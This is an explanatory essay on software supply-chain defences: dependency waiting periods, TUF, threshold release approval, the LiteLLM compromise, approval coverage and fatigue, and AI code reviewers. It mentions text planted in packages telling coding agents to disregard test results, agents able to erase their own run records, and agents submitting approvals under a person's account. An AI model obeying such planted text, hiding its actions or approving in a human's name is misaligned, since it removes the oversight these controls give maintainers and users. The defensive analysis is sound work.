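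Waiting periods for dependency updates began as a way to avoid broken builds. Renovate, a tool that updates dependencies, introduced one in 2019 because npm let authors withdraw a package within 72 hours of its release. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot. Only 135 adopted its waiting period in the first ten months, mostly for security reasons, and many did so because an automatic checker had warned them. The most common choice was seven days.

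Waiting has since become much more common. *Package Manager Trends* (Nesbitt, 2026) lists npm, Yarn and six other tools that added support for it between May and early September 2026, and Dependabot now waits three days by default.

The setting doesn't always work as users expect. In May 2026, a contributor to Nx, a tool for building software, installed a malicious package that was 77 minutes old, even though the project had set a seven-day wait. As Nesbitt recounts in *Unfinished Work in Package Security*, the project used an old version of its package manager, pnpm, which ignored the setting. Credentials stolen during that installation contributed to a malicious Nx release a week later. The latest major versions of npm and pnpm stop with an error when they don't recognise a setting.

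Newer tools have exceptions too. By default, pnpm waits one day before installing a new version, but it accepts a version less than a day old if no older one fits the request. The wait is strict only when the user sets it explicitly. Bundler, which installs Ruby packages, accepts versions with no publication date (Shibata, *Cool down before you install*, 2026). PyPI now refuses new files for releases more than 14 days old (SC Media, *GitHub and PyPI implement new security measures against supply-chain attacks*, 2026), which prevents an attacker from adding a malicious file to an old release that users already trust.

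#### Delayed fixes, and what happens if everyone waits

A waiting period also delays security fixes. If version 2.4.1 of the date library fixes a vulnerability that attackers are already exploiting, a seven-day wait gives them another week. Dependabot, Renovate and Hex, the package manager for Elixir and Erlang, have added exceptions for security updates. Nesbitt argues that users need a reviewed route for urgent fixes, and prefers a shared, funded service over separate exceptions in every project.

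Another objection is that waiting stops working if everyone does it, but that depends on who discovers the malware. If victims discover it, a universal seven-day wait delays the discovery by seven days, and *r* grows along with *w*. If researchers and scanners discover it by inspecting new files, *r* stays the same. In the TanStack attack, the first warnings came from a scanner and a researcher. *Rust 1.100 Will Add Dependency Cooldowns to Cargo* (Gooding, 2026) similarly describes Rust's upcoming option as giving scanners and maintainers time to catch malicious releases.

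The xz backdoor supports the objection, because Freund discovered it through slow logins on a machine running it. If nobody had installed the new version, there would have been no slow logins to notice. Debian partly addresses both objections by first sending new packages to a version of Debian for people who accept more risk, then moving them on after a delay that is shorter for urgent updates.

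### Agents that install and publish quickly

Agents often choose the newest version of a package. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) gave two coding agents 60 programming tasks, three times each, without telling them which packages to use. One agent ran on Claude Opus 5.5 and the other on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In all 61 valid runs with npm or PyPI packages, the agents declared the latest release or a range that included it. This is partly because the usual install commands fetch the newest version by default.

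The researchers approve of this behaviour because older versions may contain known vulnerabilities. Their tool, also called YUL, stops an agent from declaring an outdated version and gives it the latest version number. They also criticise waiting periods for delaying updates. Their experiment didn't include malicious releases, but a tool with this rule would have rejected the previous, safe version of Axios in favour of a malicious one published ten minutes earlier.

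*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026), a study of pull requests in 2,807 popular repositories, found that version updates made up 25.5% of agents' dependency changes, compared with 15.8% of people's.

Dependabot's three-day default doesn't help when an agent runs the install command itself. Ines has to set the waiting period in the package manager on every machine the agent uses, check that the installed version supports it, and keep the setting where the agent can't change it.

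Frequent publishing makes unplanned releases harder for people to notice. If Ines and Tomas release the date library once a month, an email about an unplanned version will probably catch their attention. If their agent publishes ten small updates a day, they will soon stop reading the emails. Nobody seems to have measured this effect, but automatic rules already have trouble telling unusual releases from malicious ones. Santos-Grueiro tested a pnpm rule that rejects a release with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier one. The rule flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases, along with 60 harmless ones published within 90 days of the attacks.

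A program can compare every new version on npm and every new entry in Rekor with a list of the releases that Tomas approved, so Ines doesn't have to judge whether a release looks unusual. This works as well for ten releases a day as for one a month, as long as the agent can't add to the list.

### Agents that watch

Agents could also do much of the monitoring, since they can read every new release at any hour. The best evidence is Socket's six-minute detection time for TanStack, but Socket sells the scanner, and the result doesn't show how many harmless packages the scanner flagged that day.

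False alarms matter because nearly all new releases are harmless. Suppose, as an invented example, that a registry receives 50,000 new versions a day, ten of them malicious. An agent that caught all ten but wrongly flagged one harmless version in a thousand would raise about 60 alarms a day, 50 of them false. A small team could check that many. If the agent wrongly flagged one in a hundred, there would be about 500 false alarms a day, and the registry could hardly remove packages based on the agent's flags alone.

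A monitoring agent, like an agent that sorts rebuild mismatches, reads text that an attacker may have written. It should therefore be able to delay a release or call a person, but not to end the waiting period early. Legitimate packages can also contain instructions aimed at agents. According to Nesbitt, the Java testing library jqwik openly includes text in its test output that tells coding agents to disregard the results.

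An agent that monitors both the pipeline and the registry could sometimes raise an alarm before a malicious release exists. Zanki (2026), in *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain*, reported that workflows designed to steal secrets ran in LiteLLM's repository 11 days before users received the malware.

### Run records that an intruder can delete

To notice such a workflow, a monitor needs the pipeline's run records, which show what ran, when and with what result. On GitHub, anyone with write access to a repository can delete the record of a finished run, as the LiteLLM intruders did. The DigiNotar intruders could likewise alter the records on the servers they had broken into.

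Rekor can't replace these records because it covers only what a workflow signs, so a workflow that steals secrets without signing anything leaves no entry.

Ines can have each run's record copied to a separate service as the run proceeds, using a credential that can add records but not delete them. Otherwise, an agent with write access to the repository could erase the record of its own run.

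## Release approval by several parties

Threshold approval is meant to prevent a malicious release, whereas logs and waiting periods limit the harm from one that is already public. It requires at least *k* out of *n* authorised parties to consent to an action. Suppose a third maintainer, Leila, joins the date library and the three adopt a two-of-three rule. Any two of them can then release a version, but none can do it alone.

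A program that requires several parties to approve a release must not count repeat signatures from one signer as separate approvals. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on controls built into computer hardware, describes a short procedure for approving a device update. The device checks each signature against the signer's public key, counts each signer once and accepts the update when the count reaches the required number, *k*. But the device identifies signers only by their keys, so a person with two keys could be counted twice.

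### Keys, accounts and people

If the date library's rule counts keys, Ines might hold two of the three. If she keeps both on her laptop, a thief who takes it can release a version alone. Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010) warn in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* that keys stored together have "the security properties of a single key". Keeping the second key in a bank safe would protect the library from the thief, but not from Ines's own mistakes, because she could still sign with both.

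If the rule counts accounts and Ines's AI agent has its own account, her approval and the agent's would count as two. She would still control both accounts, because she created the agent's and can log in to it.

A second person is better protection than a second account, because Tomas can refuse what Ines proposes. But GitHub and npm check only credentials, not who is using them. If Ines and Tomas both leave access tokens with a service that works on their behalf, an intruder in that service can approve a release as both of them without either being involved.

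There are two ways to combine approvals cryptographically. The simpler is a list of ordinary signatures, each made with a different key. The other is a threshold signature in the mathematical sense, which *A Comprehensive Survey of Threshold Signatures* (2023) defines as a scheme with one public key and a separate secret key for each party. At least *t* parties must use their secret keys to produce a single signature σ. Users run the same check as for an ordinary signature, Verify(*p*, H(*F*), σ), and don't need to know how many parties there are.

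Samuel and colleagues chose the list because it is easy to implement and avoids the complicated key setup that many threshold schemes need, but it gets longer with every signer. The list also shows which keys signed, which would help Ines if she had to investigate a bad release. Neither the list nor a threshold scheme makes the parties more independent of one another.

### The Update Framework

In August 2008, an intruder got into Fedora's software-signing server, where staff typed the passphrase that unlocked the signing key. Fedora replaced the key but delivered the new one in a package signed with the old one, so anyone who had stolen the old key could have delivered their own replacement in the same way. At about the same time, an intruder at Red Hat signed several malicious versions of OpenSSH, a program for remote logins. Red Hat believed that its hardware had kept the key itself safe,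 but it had no secure way to make customers' machines stop trusting the malicious files.

Samuel and colleagues designed The Update Framework, or TUF, so that an update system could survive the loss of some of its keys. It grew out of an updater for Tor, the anonymity software. TUF divides the signing work among four roles, each with its own keys:

| Role | What its holders sign | What an attacker can do with this role's keys alone |
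| --- | --- | --- |
| Root | The list of keys for every role, and how many of them must sign | Deliver malicious software |
| Targets | The list of genuine files, with their hashes | Nothing immediate |
| Release | The list of current versions of the other lists | Nothing immediate |
| Timestamp | A frequent statement of which release list is the newest | Hide new updates for a while |

When a user's updater looks for a new version, it first reads the timestamp file. That file points to the current release list, which points to the current lists of keys and files. At each step the updater checks that enough of the right keys have signed, that the list hasn't expired, and that it isn't older than the last one the updater read. Finally, the updater downloads the new version and checks its hash against the one in the list of files.

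An attacker needs enough of the root keys, or enough keys from each of the other three roles, to deliver malicious software. Suppose the date library used TUF, kept the timestamp and release keys on a server, and required signatures from both of its targets keys. Ines and Tomas each hold one targets key on a separate machine. An intruder who takes over the server gets the timestamp and release keys but can't offer a malicious version. *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* (2021) also notes that a break-in at the repository exposes only the keys that are online.

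The intruder could still hide a security fix by repeating an old answer to every request, which is called a freeze attack. To limit this, TUF puts an expiry date on every list, so the attack works only until one of the lists signed with other keys expires.

The root keys need the most protection. *ASSURED* (2018), a paper on updates for small embedded devices, recommends keeping them on equipment physically disconnected from the internet. This is practical because the project seldom uses them. If Tomas loses his laptop, the root holders sign a new list without his targets key. Updaters accept the list because it carries enough root signatures, so the project can replace the lost key without relying on it. Fedora, by contrast, relied on the key it was replacing to announce the new one.

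The root list also sets the thresholds, so a root holder who wanted to reduce the number of signatures needed for a release would have to persuade enough of the others to sign the change.

Samuel and colleagues worried that small projects would create too many keys and then store them in one place. They advise a single key each for timestamp and release, and requiring several signatures only for root and targets, where even two of two gives some protection. Two of two is risky for the root role, though, because if Ines or Tomas lost a root key, the other could not authorise a replacement alone. A two-of-three rule that includes Leila would be safer. The paper also recommends generating keys with different software, because a flaw in one generator could weaken every key it made.

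They built a trial version for PyPI, which then had just over 8,000 libraries. PyPI kept the keys for the four main roles and gave each library's developer a targets role that covered only that library. A developer's stolen key would therefore have endangered one library instead of the whole registry. The list of current versions was about 1.5 megabytes, or 460 kilobytes compressed, close to the 446 kilobytes that Python's installer already downloaded on each run.

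TUF's protection depends on how a project uses its keys. Samuel and colleagues assume that the project's internal processes are secure, and they treat anyone who can get any file signed as having the key. If Ines stores both targets keys in the pipeline so that her agent can release at any hour, an intruder there could sign a malicious file with both keys, and updaters would accept it because it met the two-of-two rule.

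### Staged publishing on npm

npm's staged publishing divides the work between a pipeline, which uploads a file to the queue, and a maintainer, who approves its release with a second factor. The upload itself needs no second factor, so the pipeline can run at night with nobody present. The maintainer can download the file to inspect it first, and GitHub recommends approving it from a trusted device. Even the first version of a new package can go through the queue. According to npm, the public sees only an empty-looking version, numbered 0.0.0-stage, until a maintainer approves the real one.

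If Ines limits the pipeline to staging, someone who steals its identity token can no longer use it to release anything. In the TanStack attack, all 84 malicious versions would have waited in the queue, and the maintainers might have wondered why 42 packages had new versions at once. A careless maintainer could still have approved them quickly, in two batches with one second-factor check each, because a batch can include up to 100 packages but only one version of each, and the attack had two versions per package.

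InfoQ's *npm Staged Publishing Available, Adding a Human Approval Step* reports developers' reactions to the feature. The researcher Adnan Khan urged everyone to turn it on and expected it to stop worms like Shai-Hulud. One commenter called it a band-aid, and another replied that it eliminates a whole class of pipeline takeover attacks. A third described it as "a reduction in spread rate".

The feature helps against attacks that begin in the pipeline, as its defenders say. A worm that steals only a staging credential can't spread through that package until a person approves the release. The feature does much less against attackers who take over a maintainer's account, because one maintainer's approval is enough. The Axios attackers controlled the lead maintainer's npm account.

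For a project with several maintainers, staged publishing is therefore a one-of-*n* rule, meaning any one maintainer can approve a release. Adding Leila as a maintainer gives attackers another person to target, and Ines can still release without her agreement. According to InfoQ, GitHub plans to narrow the gap left by old publishing tokens that can skip the second factor. By default, these tokens would only be able to stage releases.

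### The LiteLLM compromise of October 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that lets programs use many language models. Each release required one account to start it and another to approve it. On 21 October 2026, an intruder used two stolen accounts to release a malicious version, 1.107.0.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) is the company's own account, published two days later. Jensen is LiteLLM's director of security and Wang is one of its engineers. The compromise was the project's second of the year, after one in March, and LiteLLM has acknowledged that the security improvements it made after the first did not prevent the second.

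#### A leaked key and an owner's token

The attack began on 27 May, when someone mistakenly added a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to LiteLLM's agent platform, an experimental tool that ran coding agents in the cloud and let them open pull requests on GitHub. Staff quickly noticed the error, removed the file and noted that the exposed keys needed to be revoked, but nobody revoked the master key. The intruder used it to enter the platform on 10 October, 136 days after it was exposed.

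The platform needed a GitHub credential to open pull requests. LiteLLM had given it a login token from the account that owned its GitHub organisation, without narrowing the token's scope, although it could have created a service account with access to a few repositories. The intruder took the token and gained the owner's power over every repository.

GitHub normally makes an owner pass another identity check before certain sensitive changes. Tokens of this type are exempt because GitHub issues them after the owner has passed a second-factor check. The token therefore showed that the owner had logged in at some point, but not that the owner was present on 10 October.

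The intruder used the owner's access to run workflows that collected secrets from LiteLLM's pipelines, including similar GitHub tokens belonging to two engineers with maintainer rights. The intruder started the workflows within about a minute of each other, according to the timeline in The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026).

#### The approvals that held

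LiteLLM kept its release instructions in a separate repository and tightly restricted who could approve changes to them. The intruder first used the normal approval process to propose a change that would have made the release pipeline fetch its package from a look-alike repository. Jensen and Wang report that the restrictions prevented the intruder from getting the approval needed to merge the change.

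The approval rule stopped an intruder who already had several stolen identities. The intruder then used the owner's token to turn off the restrictions and made the change directly. This left more conspicuous traces in GitHub's records, which Jensen and Wang think the intruder had been trying to avoid.

#### Two tokens and one release

The intruder still had to start and approve a release. Normally, an authorised engineer starts it and a special account approves it. That account is locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, so a token copied from another account wouldn't have been enough. But earlier that week the company had relaxed the rule to release more often and add bug fixes to older versions. Any engineer could now start a release and any other could approve it. The intruder started one with the first engineer's token and approved it with the second's.

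The timeline from The Hacker News, with LiteLLM's own account of when it learned of the attack, shows how the morning went:

| Time on 21 October (UTC) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 10:08–11:08 | The intruder overrides the restrictions and redirects the release pipeline |
| 11:39–11:40 | The pipeline publishes the malicious version on PyPI |
| 11:46 | Container images, which are ready-to-run copies of the software, appear in two other registries |
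| 11:53–11:54 | The intruder deletes the records of the runs |
| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reports the attack |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM learns of the malicious release |
| 13:23 | PyPI blocks the version |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing or replacing the affected images in one of those registries |

The intruder finished changing the pipeline at least half an hour before the release. An alert about the disabled restrictions could have prevented the release if it had reached someone able to lock the pipeline. But this was between three and four in the morning in California, whose time zone LiteLLM uses in its report, so the alert would have had to wake somebody.

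LiteLLM wrote that its own pipeline had "built, signed and published" the malicious version, so checking the pipeline's signature could not have warned users.

A single token could turn off all of these rules, which was a greater weakness than the relaxed rule. LiteLLM points out that the owner's token would have let the intruder relax or remove that rule anyway. The office device would have forced the intruder to make one more conspicuous change, but that might have gone unnoticed too, since nobody reacted in time when the intruder disabled the other restrictions.

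The intruder was an outsider, and no AI agent misbehaved. The agents matter here because LiteLLM had built a platform for them and given that platform far more access than the agents needed to open pull requests.

### How much a second approver adds

Stealing two approvers' tokens can be little harder than stealing one if the approvers are not independent. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 1% chance each year of compromising any particular approver. If the two approvers are independent, the chance of compromising both is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%, so the second approver makes a successful attack a hundred times less likely.

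Now suppose both approvers leave their tokens on one platform, which also has a 1% chance of compromise. An attacker can get both tokens by breaking into the platform or by compromising the two people separately. The chance of losing both tokens is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or about 1%. The second approver adds almost no protection, as with rebuilders that share a component. Even if the platform had only a 0.1% chance of compromise, the total would be about 0.11%, eleven times as high as for independent approvers.

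In general, the chance of compromising both approvers is P(A) × P(B | A), where P(B | A) is the chance of getting the second approver's credential once the attacker has the first. If the approvers are independent, P(B | A) is still 1%. In LiteLLM's case, the owner's token gave the intruder access to the places where both engineers' tokens were stored, so getting the second token was hardly harder than getting the first.

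The choice of *k* and *n* also affects how easily a project can release when it needs to. The next table keeps the 1% chance of compromise and assumes, again for illustration, that each approver is reachable 90% of the time. It treats the approvers as independent in both respects:

| Rule | Chance that an attacker controls enough approvers | Chance that enough approvers are reachable |
| --- | --- | --- |
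| 1 of 1 | 1% | 90% |
| 1 of 2 | 1.99% | 99% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.01% | 81% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 97.2% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.0001% | 72.9% |

For the date library, two of three looks like the best choice. It is slightly less secure than two of two, but a release waits for a missing approver about 3% of the time instead of 19%. The 1-of-2 row corresponds to npm's staged publishing with two maintainers. Having a second maintainer makes it easier to reach an approver but nearly doubles an attacker's chance.

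### Separate custody, presence and control of the rule

A threshold works only if the approvers keep their credentials apart. Ines and Tomas should each hold a credential that the other can't use and that no shared service stores. The pipeline's secret store counts as a shared service, because anyone who can run a suitable workflow may be able to read the secrets in it, as happened at LiteLLM. If Ines's agent needs a credential, she can give it a separate one that can open pull requests but not approve them.

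An approval should also show that a person is present at that moment. A stored token can't show this, because it works even when its owner is away. A hardware key that the approver has to touch for each approval is much better evidence. So is a code from the approver's phone, unless the approver has given an agent the secret that generates the codes so that it can release without asking. Presence doesn't prove that the approver examined what they were approving.

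The people who request a release must also be unable to switch off the approval rule. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that an update can change how a device accepts later updates. An attacker could therefore obtain approval for one harmless-looking change that lets the next update through with a single signature. If Ines alone owns the date library's GitHub organisation, an attacker would need only her owner's token to remove a two-of-three rule there.

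TUF protects its signature thresholds by requiring the root role's threshold of signatures to change them. A project can also have a separate service enforce its approval rule. npm's staged publishing requires the approver to have an npm account, so a token stolen from a GitHub owner would not by itself let an intruder approve a file on npm. In LiteLLM's case, the agent platform held the token of a GitHub owner who could change the project's approval rule.

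Someone must always be able to change a rule, if only to replace a maintainer who leaves. For the date library, a sensible arrangement would be that two of the three maintainers must approve any change that weakens the rule, all three are notified, and the change takes effect a day later. Changes that strengthen the rule could take effect at once. The notice and delay would give the third maintainer a chance to stop an intruder who had stolen the other two maintainers' credentials.

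### The cost in speed

LiteLLM had a practical reason to relax its rule, because the device was in one office and the company wanted to publish more releases and bug fixes than usual. Security fixes can also be urgent. LiteLLM says attackers with AI agents can use a public fix to work out how to exploit the fault before users have updated. It plans to give its enterprise customers the most serious fixes privately before publishing them.

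If LiteLLM had kept the stricter rule, every release would have waited until someone could use the device. The delay might be short during office hours but could last all night otherwise. Agents that prepare several releases a day make this worse, because each release interrupts a person. If the interruptions are frequent enough, a company will be tempted to remove the device from the process, as LiteLLM did.

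But the company could have made approvals faster without accepting ordinary tokens. It could have given similar devices to several engineers in different places, so that one of them was usually available. It could also have grouped routine fixes into fewer releases. Someone would have to manage the extra devices, and users would wait longer for some fixes, but these drawbacks seem small for a package downloaded tens of thousands of times in two hours.

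*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests requiring different numbers of signatures for different types of update. For example, the date library could require one approval for a test version that users have to request by name, and two for a version that they receive automatically.

Withdrawing a release should be easier than publishing one. After LiteLLM learned of the attack, PyPI blocked the malicious version within about half an hour, but removing the container images took almost an hour longer. Jensen and Wang explain that the company first had to wake the people with access to the container registry. If any engineer on duty could have hidden the images, fewer users would have downloaded them.

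If one person can withdraw a release, an attacker with a single stolen account could hide an important security fix. The other maintainers would probably notice and restore it, so the harm is easier to undo than that of a credential-stealing release. For the date library, any one maintainer, or even a monitoring agent, could be allowed to hide a new version, as long as restoring it requires two people.

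## What an approval covers when an agent prepares the change

An approval can fail to protect users even if nobody steals a credential. Suppose the date library's AI agent proposes a new release workflow that runs a script. Tomas reads the workflow file and approves it, but the agent edits the script the next day, so the version that runs is one he never saw. With LiteLLM's two stolen tokens, the approval covered the release, but neither engineer had given it. A project therefore has to know both whether an authorised person approved and whether the approval covered what ran.

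### The approved file and the files behind it

*When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (Hossen, 2026) illustrates the problem of coverage with a workflow file called deploy.yml. The file mainly starts Terraform, a tool that creates cloud servers, storage and access rights from descriptions in other files. A reviewer approves deploy.yml, and the approval system records its hash. Before the workflow runs, someone edits one of the Terraform files so that the deployed program may also write to a storage area. The system hashes deploy.yml again, gets the same value and allows the deployment, which now includes a permission that nobody approved.

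Hossen defines a run's authority set as the repository files that the run will read, according to its configuration. An approval is sound if it records the hash of every file in this set, because then none of them can change unnoticed. It is exact if it records those hashes and no others, because then a change to an unrelated file doesn't cancel it. The approval in the example records only the hash of deploy.yml, so it is unsound. If the reviewer had approved deploy.yml, all the Terraform files and the user manual, the approval would have been sound but not exact. Some tools load every file in a folder, so a sound approval must also record which files the folder contains, or someone could add a file unnoticed.

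An attacker who has permission to edit one of the other files can do this without forging an approval. In a local copy of a public repository, Hossen changed one line of a settings file to lower the number of approvers required for high-risk changes from one to zero. The approved policy file took that number from the settings file, so the policy file itself did not change and its hash check still passed.

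To see how often ordinary development opens this gap, Hossen searched GitHub for files that hand part of their work to others, and traced the references by hand. The final sample had 20 repositories, with authority sets of between 2 and 44 files. Hossen then went through up to 500 commits in each:

| Commits | Number |
| --- | --- |
| All commits examined | 5,251 |
| Changed at least one file in the authority set | 542 |
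| Changed the approved file | 246 |
| Changed only other files in the set | 296 |

Checking only the approved file would have missed 296 of the 542 relevant commits (54.6%), none of which was part of an attack.

The exact percentage is uncertain because one repository supplied 130 of the 296 commits, and without it the share falls to 43.6%. Hossen also picked repositories in which one file relies on others, so the sample can't show how common such workflows are. The commits show when a standing approval would have gone out of date, but not how often anyone deployed something unapproved.

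### Approving a whole commit

The simplest remedy is to approve a commit and run exactly that commit. Its hash covers every file in the repository, so the approval is sound for any task. This suits a single release, such as version 2.4.1. Tomas approves the commit, and the workflow builds it even if the branch has changed by the time the job starts.

Tying approval to a single commit works poorly for standing approvals, such as permission for an agent to run the same deployment command whenever it needs to. Every later commit ends the approval, even one that corrects a spelling mistake in the manual. In Hossen's sample, somebody would have had to renew the approval after each of the 5,251 commits. An approval tied to the authority set would have needed renewing after 542 of them, about one in ten. People who receive ten times as many requests will probably read each one less carefully, which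 could offset some of the added safety.

Approving a commit also doesn't cover anything from outside the repository, such as downloaded packages. The malicious code in the TanStack attack came from a cache, so a maintainer could have approved the right commit and still released malware. With npm's staged publishing, the maintainer approves the finished file, including anything the build added. Tomas then knows users will get the file he approved, but he may need a scan or an independent rebuild to find out what is in it.

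### Letting the agent list the files

An agent that has just read the repository is an obvious candidate to work out which files belong to the authority set. Hossen tested this with two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, on four tasks. When the approval record could hold a set of files, the agents' records covered every file that Hossen's audit had found in the workspace in 59 of 62 runs. Of those 59 records, only 24 matched the audited set exactly. The other 35 included extra files, which is safe but leads to unnecessary requests.

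All three failures came from Claude Code on a Terraform deployment. Two of the records listed five workflow files and none of the 42 Terraform files, but they were properly formatted and had a correct hash. The third covered every file in the repository but wrote file paths in a non-standard way, so a checker would have rejected it. Across 16 runs of the Terraform task, the agents produced five different sets.

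Hossen ran the tests in June 2026 with models that newer ones have since replaced, and turned off reasoning for the model behind Codex, so current agents may do better. But even a low failure rate is a problem when a bad record looks just like a good one. An agent that prepares a change also shouldn't decide how much of it the approval covers. Hossen recommends that the checking program compute the hash itself and take the list of files from a source it can verify, such as the deployment tool's own record of what it read or a reviewed list in the repository. The agent's list can still serve as a proposal.

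### Whose decision the record shows

*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines whether a person approved a change at all. Manji, the technical lead of the London start-up Bashi AI, studied the records of the company's three-person engineering team. The team's main branch accepted a change only after it passed a test and an account other than the author's approved it. Between 3 and 16 October 2026, all 263 merges into that branch, not counting those by an automatic updating tool, met this rule.

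For 71 of the changes, or 27%, the only valid approval came from Manji's account, and an AI agent had submitted that approval. In 57 of the 71, the change also carried a marker showing that an agent had worked on it. GitHub recorded each one as a change made by one person and approved by another.

Manji had made the decision on some of the 71 changes and let an agent pass it on, had left other decisions to the agents, and kept no record of which were which. Manji advises giving agents their own accounts and counting approvals only from a list of people, who approve with credentials that no agent holds. A note from the agent that "Manji agreed" would not be enough, because the agent could write it whether or not Manji had.

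An approval can also cover less than it seems to. In the records, one engineer approved two changes on the condition that someone also fix a misleading figure. GitHub counted both as ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix. The engineer could have avoided this by formally requesting changes, which GitHub treats differently from an approval with a comment.

In another case, an agent merged seven pull requests in 58 seconds. Each was built on top of another, so every merge changed the next pull request, and six of the seven approvals were for outdated versions. GitHub allowed this because the merges went into working branches that the rule didn't cover. When the combined change reached the protected main branch, GitHub cancelled the outdated approval and an engineer had to approve again. SLSA's highest source level also requires reviewers to approve the final version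 of a change, including anything added during the review.

### Approval fatigue

People who receive many requests may stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Claude Code can ask for permission before it runs a command or changes a file, and users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands are probably safe. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do object when asked about something larger.

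Anthropic had a research company test 1,053 paid professionals. Partway through a coding session, the company replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of the professionals, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check that uses an AI model to judge each command blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

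The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also used the results to justify making the automatic check its default. Still, the artificial setting alone doesn't easily explain the fall from 17% to 5%, because the setting was also artificial at the start of the session.

Developers' own reports are consistent with this. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said the same. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved without a close look, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The sample wasn't representative, and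 the survey can't show why the two groups differed.

People also approve things they can't judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files, and linked 80 of them to users who had turned on automatic approval and 31 to approval requests that showed a command but not its effects. A command that runs a setup script looks routine, but whoever approves it also approves everything in the script. Hossen found the same gap in deployments.

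Approval requests that show the exact differences between old and new code may help. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected those differences were less likely to approve changes to deployment settings without question. But a tool shouldn't stop asking because a person has approved many requests in a row. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that people may approve repeatedly out of fatigue or pressure to deliver, without trusting the agent any more than before.

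### Review when there are more changes to read

Reviewing a pull request usually takes more thought than approving a single command, but reviewers also have more to read than they used to. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 at a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output of merged changes with AI. After ten months, the company had nearly reached that target and labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

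The number of pull requests per reviewer also doubled. Automated review soon covered more changes than human review did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without commenting. Yet the share of changes that the company later had to undo or repair didn't rise, which suggests that lighter review didn't let through many more ordinary bugs. This is weaker evidence about malicious changes, because a single one among 196,212 could do great harm without noticeably affecting that share.

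*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews for 400 people who had repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests in public projects in 2025. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over roughly the same period, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general.

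Yu and colleagues favour habit as the explanation because the reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less. They had no direct measure of code quality, however. The agents may have improved during those months, and better code could reasonably receive more approvals and fewer comments.

Other studies are less alarming. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that, in popular projects, agents' changes showed signs of security weaknesses no more often than people's did. A study of 278,790 review conversations, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. Missing review also predates coding agents. In an average project covered by *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), maintainers merged 34.5% of agents' changes and 30.5% of people's changes without human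 review.

### Whether an AI reviewer can be the second party

If people can't read everything, a project might let an AI reviewer supply one of the required approvals. GitHub has dealt with automated approvals for years. In January 2022, it added a setting that stops pipeline workflows from approving pull requests, because a developer could otherwise use a workflow to approve a change that nobody else had read (GitHub, 2022). Organisations had to turn the setting on themselves, since GitHub didn't want to break existing workflows.

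By March 2026, GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot, was doing more than one in five code reviews on the site, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*. Its reviews were comments that didn't count as approvals. In September 2026, GitHub announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* that administrators can let them count. The option is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. GitHub cancels Copilot's approval when someone adds a new commit, as it does with a person's.

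In August, GitHub (2026) had also extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent. If a project can combine the two features, Copilot could both write a change and give the required approval.

Another weakness is that Copilot takes its review instructions from the branch that contains the proposed change, according to GitHub's documentation. This lets developers test new instructions before merging them, but whoever proposes a change can also alter the instructions Copilot uses to review it. Ines should therefore not let Copilot approve changes to the instruction files or the release workflow.

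If one person writes a change and Copilot approves it, the change could meet GitHub's approval rule but not the highest level of SLSA's source track, which requires two people. SLSA recommends automated tests as a separate control, but they don't replace either person.

It is also debatable whether the person who gives an agent a task can review the result. That person is a second reader if the agent is the author, but is reviewing their own work if the agent is only a tool. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* points out that independent review has become either more common or less common since agents arrived, depending on which view one takes. In its 2025 instructions for Copilot's coding agent, GitHub treated the person as the author, so whoever assigned a task to the agent couldn't give the required approval. This is the safer choice for a release rule, because someone who has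 described a feature to an agent is likely to share its misunderstandings.

The Linux kernel project focuses more on responsibility than on counting approvals. Contributors add a "Signed-off-by" line with their name to certify that they have the right to submit the code. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding this line. The person who submits the change must review all AI-generated code, add the line and take full responsibility. An assistant that finds a bug must leave the report for that person to review and "must never send anything itself".

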